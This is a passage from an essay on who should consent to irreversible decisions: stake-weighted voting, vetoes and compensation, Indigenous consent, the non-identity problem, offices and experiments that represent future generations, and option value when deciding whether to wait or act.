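Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between the available options affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election, and someone with no stake gets no vote.

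A plan might benefit nine people by 1 unit each and harm a tenth by 20. If each person has one vote, it passes nine to one, although it does more harm than good. If votes are weighted by each person's stake, it fails 20 to nine. Giving the tenth person a veto would also block it. With different numbers, the weighted vote and the veto can lead to different outcomes.

| Plan | Equal votes | Stake-weighted votes | Veto for the person who loses | Full compensation |
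|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine gain 1, one loses 20 | Passes, 9 to 1 | Fails, 9 to 20 | Blocked unless that person agrees | Impossible: the gains are 11 short |
| Nine gain 1, one loses 8 | Passes, 9 to 1 | Passes, 9 to 8 | Blocked unless that person agrees | Possible, with 1 left over |
| Thirty gain 1, one loses 20 | Passes, 30 to 1 | Passes, 30 to 20 | Blocked unless that person agrees | Possible, with 10 left over |

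If everyone votes for their own interests, comparing the weights on each side amounts to adding up the gains and losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version that can give priority to people who are badly off. Let *I* be a measure of how well a person does under an option, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as *I* gets larger. The person's weight in a vote between options *x* and *y* is

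|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

and the option that wins is the one with the higher total of *f*(*I*) across everyone.

Suppose *f* is the square root, each person who gains goes from 100 to 101, and the person who loses falls from 25 to 5. The loser's weight is 5 − 2.24, or 2.76, and each gainer's is about 0.05. It now takes 56 gainers to outvote the loser, compared with 21 if *f* makes no adjustment. But stake-weighted voting still lets enough small gains outweigh any finite loss, which is what Scanlon's ban on adding up different people's complaints was meant to prevent.

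Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting still serves a purpose when the stakes are known, because people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which way that person would vote. For example, an official can see that a dam will transform life in a valley and still not know whether the residents want it.

Measuring stakes is harder. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a theory of social justice to decide which interests matter and how much. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) object that people disagree about justice, so whoever chooses the theory settles part of the dispute before anyone votes. This is a serious problem when whoever takes the action also measures the stakes, as a company would if it weighed everyone else's stake in its own superintelligence.

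Angell and Huseby also claim that the scheme can give a barely affected person more weight than someone whose life plans depend on the result, if the first has less than justice requires. That seems to misread the formula, which depends on the difference between the options. A small difference gives a small weight unless the person is so badly off that even a slight change matters a lot.

Angell and Huseby also want votes in proportion to stakes, but they base this on personal autonomy. Suppose three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different one of them and very little to the other two. If each person supports only the proposal that matters to them, equal votes defeat all three by two to one. Weighted votes can pass all three, so each person gets the result they care about most. Angell and Huseby accept that rich people may sometimes get more influence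 because they have more interests at stake, but they deny that a large sum of money is necessarily a large stake. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a poor community's way of life depends.

### Voice, vote, veto and compensation

People can influence a decision without voting on it. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and belonging to a union. A weaker protection is a rule requiring decision makers to review how their plans affect others.

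Giving people a voice takes little effort, so any significant and foreseeable effect on them should be enough to earn one. Decision makers can also learn things from them that they didn't know. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation put about $100 million into AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked. Some critics say the higher pay in AIDS work had drawn doctors and other health workers away from primary care. The people who suffered had little opportunity to influence the foundation's plans. Even when people have a voice, decision makers can listen and still go ahead.

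Voting makes more sense when people have to share one outcome and have broadly similar stakes in it, but it gives little protection to a small group with much more to lose. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, notes that a minority such as the Navajo in the United States may lack the votes to defend its interests. She also worries that giving votes to affected outsiders would let them override a community whose values they don't share.

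The case for a veto is strongest when an action would take away something a person already has a claim to, and neither repair nor money could make up for the loss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that human rights already give people this kind of control over matters in which they alone have a stake, such as what they think and whether anyone may beat them. Similarly, a passenger with a confirmed seat can refuse to give it up because the seat is theirs, even though money could often make up for losing it. A rejected suitor may lose far more than the passenger but has no veto, because they had no claim to the marriage.

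Vetoes become unworkable when too many people hold them. Everyone has a claim to their own life, and if each person could veto any action that might kill them, the result would be the society of stalemate that Hansson warned about. A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. In the table's second plan, the person who stands to lose 8 could demand almost 9 for agreeing. That may be fair when somebody wants to buy a person's home, but it is much less fair when one holdout can stop a measure that would save many lives. When a risk falls on a whole population, a collective decision probably has to replace individual vetoes, whatever majority it requires.

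Compensation suits losses that money can repair, and people should be able to claim it whether or not they had a vote. If spraying ruins a foreign farmer's harvest, the farmer is owed payment even if the farmer's own government voted for the programme. Bargaining is a poor way to set the amount. Thomas Christiano, another contributor Fung and Gray discuss, points out that the party with more at stake often has less bargaining power because its alternatives are worse. A farmer who needs money immediately may accept much less than the harvest was worth. People who may starve should have a say before the decision is made, even if they are promised payment afterwards.

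### Free, prior and informed consent

International law has a standard of consent for Indigenous peoples. The UN General Assembly's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples refers repeatedly to their "free, prior and informed consent". Roughly, this means agreement that a people gives without coercion, before the action starts and with adequate information. The declaration is not a treaty, although some countries have since written it into their own law.

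The people concerned give this consent as a group, through their own representative institutions, so the state's wider electorate can't give it for them. Not every member has to agree, whereas in medicine every patient must. The boundary problem returns on a smaller scale, because someone has to determine which institutions speak for a people and whom they represent.

People disagree about whether the consent standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples amounts to a veto, and the declaration's wording differs between articles. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting measures that may affect them. Some governments read this as a duty to seek consent but not necessarily to obtain it. Many Indigenous organisations answer that consent means little if a state can proceed after a refusal. Canada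 was one of four countries that voted against the declaration in 2007, partly out of concern that the consent provisions might work as a veto. It later endorsed the declaration.

Two other articles are stricter. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent and also requires agreement on fair compensation. Article 29 requires states to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on their lands without consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in 2007, in a case about logging and mining on the land of the Saramaka, a tribal people in Suriname. It held that for large projects with a major impact on their territory, the state had to obtain their consent as well as consult them.

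So the duty to consult covers almost anything that may affect a people, which makes it nearly as broad as Goodin's principle, while the clearest vetoes protect them against losing their land or having it poisoned. That seems a sensible way to match protections to stakes. But those vetoes don't clearly cover solar geoengineering, because particles in the upper atmosphere could change the weather over a people's land without anyone storing anything there.

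Indigenous peoples have taken different positions on geoengineering. Kyle Whyte reports in *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses* that the Anchorage Declaration, a 2009 statement by Indigenous peoples, called it a "false solution". But the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation took part in an ocean fertilisation experiment at Haida Gwaii, off Canada's Pacific coast. A 2012 UN report found that Indigenous and local communities showed little support for geoengineering and were strongly reluctant about large outdoor experiments, though not all of them wanted to stop laboratory work or computer modelling.

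Whyte has a deeper doubt about asking for consent at this point, because Indigenous peoples never consented to the colonial institutions that helped make them vulnerable to climate change and put geoengineering on the agenda. Researchers who ask only whether Indigenous peoples would accept a particular project leave out much of what those peoples might want to discuss. Even a people with a veto over the final proposal may have had no say in which proposals were considered.

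## What can stand in for the consent of future people?

People born a century from now can object to an irreversible action only after it has done its damage, whereas living people whom a government leaves out of a decision can object now, sometimes in time to change it. A decision maker might try to imagine what future people would say, as doctors do for an unconscious patient, but a large enough decision determines which future people will exist, while the patient exists whatever the doctors decide. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) argues in *Representing future generations* that even a hypothetical agreement can't coherently include people whose existence it would prevent.

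### The non-identity problem

Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If a couple conceives even a moment later, they will almost certainly have a different child. So any policy that changes where people work, when they travel or whom they meet also changes who is born, and the effect spreads with each generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would very likely not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

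The philosopher Derek Parfit showed how awkward this is for ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes his best-known case, in which a community chooses between depleting its natural resources and conserving them. Compared with conservation, depletion leads to a slightly higher quality of life for the next two centuries and a much lower one after that.

If a community depletes its resources, a woman born three hundred years later may live badly, though her life is still worth living. If the community had conserved, her ancestors would have had children at other times and with other partners, and she would never have been born. She can't say that depletion made her worse off, and neither can anyone else alive in her time. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, the community has done nothing wrong. Parfit thought this conclusion plainly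 false, because such a large fall in the quality of life must be some reason not to deplete.

The same reasoning undermines appeals to future people's consent. If we could ask the people who would exist under depletion whether they accept it, they would have little reason to refuse, because they would owe their lives to it. The people who would exist under conservation would have just as little reason to refuse conservation. Everyone a policy brings into existence would approve of it, so their approval gives us no basis for choosing between the two.

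Some victims of long-lasting actions can still make an ordinary complaint of harm. The philosopher David Heyd imagines someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. If burying the glass changed the time of conception, that child may owe its existence to the act, but a neighbour's child who steps on the glass does not. A child who is already alive when a state begins spraying particles can also complain of a failed harvest ten years later. But the problem of owing one's existence to the action applies to almost everyone born centuries afterwards.

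### Whose complaint is it?

A few philosophers accept Parfit's unwelcome conclusion. David Boonin suggests that people condemn depletion because they are used to ordinary cases, in which someone who lives badly is usually worse off because of what others did. But philosophers have been well aware since the 1980s that living badly differs from being made worse off by others, and most still think depletion is wrong.

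The most common response is to drop the requirement of a victim and judge outcomes impersonally, by how much well-being they contain. Suppose conservation gives ten billion people a well-being of 80 each, and depletion gives ten billion different people 40 each. The totals are 800 billion and 400 billion, so the community should conserve. But a third policy that produced a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each would have a total of a trillion, which is higher than both. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Judging outcomes by average well-being avoids this result, but implies that it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. It also implies that adding people whose lives are slightly less hellish improves a world in which everyone's life is hellish.

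Another response is that whoever comes to exist will have rights, even if they have none now, and that people can already damage the interests those rights will protect. Some philosophers think a right is essentially a power to demand or waive something, which would exclude people who can never exercise any power over us. Others think rights protect interests, which better fits the case of babies, who have rights but cannot waive them.

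The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not exist without the contract, but the couple still seem to violate its right not to be a slave. In James Woodward's parallel case, an airline ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal wronged Smith even though it saved his life.

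Parfit replied that people who are glad to be alive would waive any right not to be born into slavery, much as a surgeon may assume that an unconscious patient would waive the right not to be cut open. But the surgeon acts for the patient's benefit, while a couple paid to have a child who will be enslaved act for the money. Assuming someone's waiver is especially suspect when the person assuming it profits from it. This point about profit helps answer the objection that such a right would also condemn an enslaved couple for having a child. The philosopher Hallie Liberto's account depends on whether people exploit those they bring into existence, and an enslaved couple do not exploit their child.

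A third group of philosophers, including Caspar Hare, describe the victim by type. Kavka's couple make things worse for "the child they have", because that phrase refers to a slave in one case and a free child in the other. Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle implies that this is wrong, since no actual child is worse off. Westeren instead attaches rights to roles, such as living in a certain place and time with some idea of a good life. People who fill the role can't complain that earlier people made them worse off, but they can complain that those people knew someone would fill it and did not prepare. This kind of complaint is recognisable from other cases, such as an engineer who owes a sound bridge to whoever crosses it in fifty years without knowing who that will be.

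An objection to human extinction has to rest on the claims of people already alive, or on an impersonal value such as the continuation of humanity. We cannot explain what future people lose by extinction by appealing to rights or roles. If a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no later people whose rights its builders had violated, and nobody to fill the roles. People have rights once they exist, but this does not imply a right to be born.

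### A floor nobody may destroy

One substitute for consent is a minimum that the living must leave intact, whatever anyone would agree to. The corresponding definition of harm, the threshold conception, avoids the non-identity problem because it never compares a person's life with their non-existence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an action harms a person only if three conditions hold. First, the action causes an existing person to be below the threshold or brings someone into existence below it. Second, the person would not be in that state if the agent had not acted. Third, if the agent couldn't avoid causing such harm, the agent failed to keep it as small as possible.

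Palombella wants the minimum to cover the basic conditions of survival, which he treats as a matter of justice rather than of generosity or anyone's idea of a good life. In his view, our right to dispose of the present does not extend to other people's future. He is concerned with catastrophic climate change, nuclear devastation and the genetic manipulation of human beings. The usual excuse, that we don't know what future people will want, is weak here. Thompson points out that nobody knows whether people in the distant future will want national parks, but they presumably won't want toxic chemicals and chronic disease.

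The threshold conception alone permits too much, because it doesn't count a loss as harm if the person stays above the minimum. A thief who takes a spare convertible from a rich man's garage would do him no harm, because he is still well off. A generation could likewise run down a flourishing world until its successors had just enough. Lukas Meyer, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, would therefore keep the ordinary comparison for people who exist anyway and use the threshold only where that comparison fails. The theft would then count as harm, but people in the distant future would still have no protection above the minimum.

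A life can be very poor even when basic needs are met. Westeren uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of the Man in the Pit, who has food and feels no pain but can choose only such things as whether to scratch his left ear. A rule that always put basic needs first would allow the living to leave their descendants with lives like his. It could also reduce the living to such lives, if some distant generation faced a disaster that only enormous savings could relieve. Westeren accepts that people may sometimes put basic needs at risk, as they do when they allow driving.

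### Keeping their choices open

Trusteeship distinguishes holding a right from using it. Parents hold some of a small child's rights "in trust," as the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg put it, and can violate them long before the child is old enough to use them. Westeren thinks the living hold future people's rights in the same way, so they should postpone irreversible commitments where they can and leave future people a varied set of options, without trying to choose their values for them.

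This rules out destroying every wild river, raising children to like artificial ones and then citing their contentment, all of which a floor or a survey of satisfied descendants would allow. People adapt, and Mark Sagoff suggests that someone with nothing to compare it with might come to regard a gondola ride on an artificial river as a wilderness experience. Later approval is poor evidence of consent if the people who wanted it also shaped the tastes behind it.

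Keeping every option open would block some good decisions, though. Destroying the last stocks of a deadly virus removes a choice, but few people would consider that a reason to keep them. Westeren allows a society to abolish what it thinks unjust, as long as it leaves institutions through which later people can reverse its mistakes. But some options exclude others. A valley can't be both a reservoir for one group's descendants and an untouched home for another's, and counting options doesn't show which use matters more.

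His final principle is that people should make the worst-off generation as able as possible to lead self-directed lives, unless this requires too much sacrifice from the living. The living have to decide how much is too much, since nobody else is there to do it, but they have a conflict of interest because they are trustees setting the limit on their own sacrifices.

Thompson gives trustees the narrower job of protecting the democratic process, so that future citizens can decide for themselves what they need. In the less demanding version, the living must leave future citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as the living have now. In the stronger version, the living must increase that capacity as far as they can without reducing control over their own decisions. Either version would forbid a government from committing its successors to rule by an AI system they could not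 replace. But a poor country with extreme heat might pass the test if its elections were honest, so the test also needs a minimum standard for living conditions.

The remaining substitute is hypothetical consent, and John Rawls's version is the best known. He asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or which generation they belonged to. These people would still know that they were all contemporaries and could not change what earlier generations had left them, so self-interest would give them little reason to save for later ones. To supply a reason, Rawls first assumed that they cared about their descendants, but such concern fades within a few generations. He later required them to choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

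That would forbid using up a resource whose loss people would have resented in their ancestors. The test is worth putting to anyone planning an irreversible step. But its result now depends on a moral condition that Rawls added, and a decision maker could apply such a condition directly, as Wong noted of hypothetical consent generally. The test is also of little help with unprecedented risks. People can ask whether they wish their great-grandparents had saved more, but no earlier generation had the chance to build a superintelligence. Also, only people left alive after a gamble can be glad that it was taken.

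### Should future numbers swamp the living?

About eight billion people are alive today. Suppose that eight trillion more will live over the coming millennia. If a decision maker counts everyone's interests equally and adds them up, a benefit to each future person outweighs a loss almost a thousand times as large to each living person. By this reasoning, if the future is long enough, people alive today have a duty to make almost any sacrifice for those who come later.

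An essay in the British magazine Prospect describes a Kantian objection that this treats people as a means of maximising some other value. It cites Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, which is the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions. Torres holds that happiness matters for the sake of people who actually exist, rather than people mattering for the sake of future happiness. Thompson's article is mostly about democracy's neglect of the future, but he also sees a virtue in that bias, since democracies are less willing than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation to a distant goal.

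The number of future people affected still matters. A leaking waste store that will poison a thousand people in 2300 is worse than one that will poison ten. But people who do not exist cannot waive the claims of someone alive now, however many of them would benefit. Nor can anyone verify how they would vote. If the all-affected principle gave each of them a ballot, they would outvote the living in every election, and whoever filled in their ballots would hold power. A company that says it is building superintelligence for trillions of people not yet born is asking for that kind of power.

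### Offices that speak for future people

Several countries have appointed someone to speak for future people inside government. *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (Smith, 2019) compares three of these offices. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set one up in 2001. Its commissioner could demand information from government bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in effect let him delay the bill. He rarely used this power openly, but it made him enemies. The Knesset did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and members complained about the cost and his authority to interfere.

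Hungary's parliamentary commissioner, an environmental ombudsman, began work in 2008. He received more than 200 substantive complaints a year and had the power to investigate them. He could also take cases to the constitutional court and suspend administrative actions, though he never suspended any. In 2011 a new constitution turned the post into that of a deputy ombudsman, who had a tiny staff and needed a superior's agreement to investigate or give an opinion.

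The Welsh office dates from 2016 and has weaker powers. A 2015 law requires Welsh ministers and other public bodies to consider future generations. The commissioner advises them, reviews their conduct and recommends changes, but cannot block anything. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around the city of Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's advice counted.

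The two offices that could delay a decision each lasted a single term in their original form, while the one that could only advise has survived. Three cases prove little, and Hungary's government was removing checks on its power generally. Still, Smith identifies a cause that would apply elsewhere. An office for future people lacks the constituency that defends most independent agencies, because the people it represents do not exist yet.

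The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, is weaker still. The governments promise to take future people's interests into account, but the declaration is not a treaty and gives nobody the authority to stop a project. It notes a proposal for a UN special envoy for future generations but does not create the post, and it schedules a review for the General Assembly session that opens in 2028.

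### The Future Design experiment

A simpler idea is to have one of the people making a decision speak for those who come later. This is the central method of Future Design, a research programme that the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo started in Japan. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested it with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology in *Negotiating with the future* (2016).

The students sat in groups of three, and five groups formed a chain of "generations". Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to divide the one they chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both sums shrank by 900 yen for the next group, and later groups could not restore them. Each group could see earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard. In seven of the twelve chains, one member of every group was told to negotiate on behalf of later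 groups, although that member was still paid from their own group's money.

Groups with such a representative chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60%), while groups without one chose it 7 times out of 25 (28%). The representatives also seem to have persuaded people, since 54% of their fellow members ended up favouring the sustainable option. The effect was greatest in groups where at least one person had scored as less concerned for others on a questionnaire. Those groups chose the sustainable option 13 times out of 21 with a representative and 0 times out of 9 without one.

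Even among the seven chains with representatives, only one chose sustainably in every round. Ten of the 33 representatives whose final opinions the researchers could classify favoured taking the larger sum. By the end of the fifth round, the larger sum available to a sixth group had fallen from 3,600 yen to an average of 1,800 yen in the chains with representatives, compared with 360 yen in the others. Halving a resource in five generations is better than almost exhausting it, but if the resource is a species, one unsustainable choice is enough to lose it permanently.

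The evidence for the main effect is also weaker than 60 independent decisions would provide, because groups in the same chain could see and follow one another's choices. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have tried to please the professors running the experiment, and that participants could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room.

Later studies had mixed results. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), individual players imagined themselves in the next generation and made a request of the present one before deciding for themselves. This made them 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably, as summarized in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In Kuo and colleagues' own online survey in Taiwan,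 with 950 valid responses, imagining future generations raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over the existing scheme by 11%, though nobody had to pay the tax they chose. They also report that a representative of future generations made little difference among city dwellers in Bangladesh, and that a similar exercise did not increase donations to environmental groups.

### A proxy whom nobody can correct

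Voters can remove a representative who misjudges them at the next election, but a proxy for future people will die before most of them can object. Shlomo Shoham, the Israeli commissioner, recalled people asking him what gave him the right to speak for the unborn, and religious politicians suspected him of promoting a secular future. He answered that he only wanted to leave future people the widest range of choices. As Smith objects, people of different faiths disagree about which choices belong in that range.

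Proxies may also favour the future people who resemble them. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) describes two experiments with more than 3,000 participants in total, using a game like the Kochi one. People chose more sustainably when the benefits would go to later members of their own group, and more selfishly when the benefits would go to outsiders. In the second experiment, the groups were Japanese and Chinese. Hungary's government seems to have spared a weakened version of its office partly because it had come to see the protection of future generations in nationalist terms. But the further ahead we look, the less we can infer from today's borders about whose descendants will live where.

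Thompson accepts that such a proxy cannot be held accountable to the people it represents. He argues that the duties of a well-defined role can partly take the place of voters, because people often come to act as their role requires. He models the role on the tribune of the plebs in ancient Rome, who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect a class that otherwise lacked a voice. He also favours assemblies of ordinary citizens, who probably resemble future citizens more than a panel of experts would. Smith makes a similar case for randomly chosen citizens who hear evidence and deliberate, and adds that a parliament can always take back the powers it gave.

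Those checks protect the living from a proxy who abuses the office. They do much less to protect future people from a mistaken or overly timid proxy, because the parliament that can dismiss the proxy is the one whose short-sightedness made the office necessary. That is a reason to give proxies more power to delay an irreversible action than to approve one. If a proxy wrongly delays a project, the living can usually overrule the decision and go ahead later, but nobody can take back an approval once the action has started. A proxy's approval should never count as future people's consent, because nobody could give the proxy that power.

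## When is it better to wait than to act?

Giving a proxy more power to delay an irreversible action than to approve one makes sense only if the delay does more good than harm. Economists found a way to calculate this in two papers published in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Claude Henry) considered land that people can develop but cannot restore. Henry's example was a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that officials who replace each uncertain benefit with its average, and then choose the larger total, will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

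Suppose a company wants to clear a forest. Clearing it now brings in $6 million this decade and $6 million next decade, or $12 million without discounting. Leaving it standing brings in nothing this decade. By next decade, a laboratory will have finished testing a plant that grows only there, and the standing forest will prove to be worth either $20 million or nothing, with equal chances. The company can still clear it then and earn $6 million.

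An official who forgets about the laboratory will let the company clear the forest now, because that is worth $12 million, while keeping the forest is worth $10 million on average and clearing it later is worth $6 million. An official who remembers the laboratory will wait to learn whether the forest is worth $20 million or nothing, which are equally likely. The forest stays if it proves valuable and the company clears it for $6 million if it doesn't, so waiting is worth $13 million on average.

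Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the general model in a notation that Michael Hanemann had introduced. The first choice is *d* = 1 for clearing the forest and *d* = 0 for leaving it. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits in the two periods, θ is the fact that nobody knows yet, and E is an average over the possible outcomes. *V*∗ is the value of a first choice if nobody will learn θ in time, and *V̂* is its value if somebody will. In millions of dollars,

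*V*∗(1) = *V̂*(1) = *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)] = 6 + 6 = 12

*V*∗(0) = *B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]} = 0 + max{10, 6} = 10

*V̂*(0) = *B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}] = 0 + ½ × 20 + ½ × 6 = 13.

The last two lines differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. Without learning, the official averages the outcomes and then picks an option, while with learning, the official picks the better option for each outcome and then averages. The difference between the two results, *V̂*(0) − *V*∗(0) = 3, is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, because the official can always ignore the test result and do what they would have done without it.

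Fisher and Hanemann apply the model to a perennial relative of corn that botanists found in remote mountains in Jalisco, Mexico, and that is immune to several major corn viruses. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion if people develop the land and $0.763 billion if they preserve it. Despite this gap, the option value is $0.328 billion, so development is worthwhile only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. An official who ignored the prospect of learning would develop the land if the immediate benefits of development were greater by any amount.

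### Two option values

Finance has a closely related measure. In a 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm that can postpone an irreversible project to the holder of a financial option, who can buy a share later but doesn't have to. Their option value is the best result for someone who can wait and learn, minus the best result for someone who must act now or never. For the forest, that is 13 − 12 = 1, not 3.

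Christian Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains why the numbers differ. Quasi-option value measures how much learning adds once people have decided to postpone. If people are going to learn more, the Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much they gain by postponing, after subtracting the best they could have done without postponing. The forest's quasi-option value of 3 does not include the $12 million the company could earn by going ahead immediately.

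To decide with the quasi-option value, an official needs two more numbers. One is the ordinary net present value, which here is the advantage of clearing the forest now over never clearing it: 12 − 10 = 2. The other is what Traeger calls the simple option value, the gain from being able to clear the forest later even if nobody has learned anything. That is zero here, because an official who had learned nothing would keep the forest. Acting now is better only if

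net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Since 2 is less than 3, it is better to wait, and the margin of 1 is the Dixit–Pindyck value.

A positive quasi-option value does not by itself show that anyone should wait. Suppose the forest could be worth at most $8 million instead of $20 million. Waiting is then worth $6 million without learning and $7 million with it, so the quasi-option value is $1 million. But clearing the forest now is worth $12 million, more than waiting even with learning, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero.

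The Dixit–Pindyck value is also the most a delay can cost and still be worthwhile. If guarding the forest for a decade cost $1.5 million, it would be better to clear it now, even though that is only half the quasi-option value. People who quote an option value should therefore say which one they mean, because the name alone may not make it clear. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines the term with a formula that gives $1 million for the forest.

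Few researchers have estimated these values for real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents implicitly wanted a discount for committing now instead of learning for another year, equal to more than 75% of what they would pay on average.

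### When waiting is not worth it

Waiting gains nothing if nobody will learn anything that could change the decision, and learning a little may not be enough. Suppose the laboratory's test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the plant is valuable. Waiting is then worth $11 million, which is less than clearing the forest at once. The test has to be right more than 90% of the time for waiting to be better. Knowing the odds also helps in deciding whether to wait, and when nobody knows them, people may turn to a precautionary principle instead.

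*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the benefits of an action gradually, and sometimes means missing the chance to act. A surgeon who waits for a perfect diagnosis may lose the patient. Waiting can also harm other people. The $6 million that nobody earns from the forest this decade might have paid for a clinic, and some of the patients it would have treated will be dead by the time the laboratory reports its results. The calculation counts their loss only as part of the $6 million. The OECD chapter notes that postponing climate policy until the science improves lets the damage from warming grow.

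Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the laboratory will learn just as much whether or not the company clears the forest. That assumption fits laboratory research on a plant, but people discover some dangers only by using a technology. Gans (2024) finds that if regulators learn about AI's harms mainly from watching people use it, faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Gradual adoption seems safer when a harm is irreversible, because discovering the harm by causing it doesn't help the people already harmed.

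A small trial may let people learn about an action before they commit to it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can install an AI system throughout its business, wait for a better one, or pay for a pilot. A firm that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own offices. A pilot lets it find out at a limited cost while leaving the larger decision open. This works when the small version behaves like the large one. An airline can try a new booking rule on a single route, but scientists would learn little from a small release of particles about how decades of spraying would affect the monsoon.

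*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers when an AI developer should pause for an extra period of safety research, and the best time may not be the beginning. A later pause can be more productive, because stronger models help with the research and its results have less time to become outdated. But the developer goes without the protection of that research until then, and the later pause may itself be more dangerous. If research is equally productive throughout and its results don't become outdated, it is best to do the research first.

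### Irreversibility on both sides

Measures taken to prevent harm can also be irreversible. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two opposing effects. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and can permanently damage ecosystems, which is a reason to cut emissions before anyone knows how bad the damage will be. But a power company that installs scrubbers on its chimneys can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring them.

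The same kind of reasoning that favored keeping the forest can also favor delaying environmental protection. In Pindyck's simplest model, uncertainty delays the decision to stop emissions. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should pay the one-off cost of stopping them once the damage per unit of pollution reaches a certain threshold. Pindyck finds that society should wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times that threshold, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 3, the damage has to reach one and a half times the ordinary threshold.

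The economist Charles Kolstad put both effects into one model. As Pindyck summarises it, if cutting emissions involves no sunk cost, the faster people learn, the less they should emit at the start. If some of the cost is sunk, learning could justify emitting either more or less at first. Economists who have tried to measure the two effects disagree about which is stronger. Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A moratorium with an end date has the same advantage over a permanent ban.

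Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe a lake that sewage is slowly filling with nutrients. If a town treats its sewage early enough, the trout may recover, perhaps after many years. If it saves money by putting off a treatment plant for too long, another species may take the trout's place, and the trout may never come back even when the water is nearly as clean as before.

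Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if people who don't act during it can expect that acting later will never be worthwhile. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting now, because only people who build the treatment plant can still change course when the information arrives. Before the critical period, the effect is ambiguous, since people can wait a little, learn something and still act in time. The town therefore needs to know roughly when the lake will be past saving, not just that it eventually will be, and it may not find out until afterwards.

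The original argument for waiting assumed an all-or-nothing choice about developing land. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions change when people can develop land by degrees. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for waiting holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

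### Whose option is it?

The forest calculation adds up all the benefits as if one person received them. Suppose instead that the company gets all the income from clearing the forest, and nearby villagers get whatever the forest is worth if it stays. The company then earns $12 million by clearing now and at most $6 million by waiting, so the option has no value to the company.

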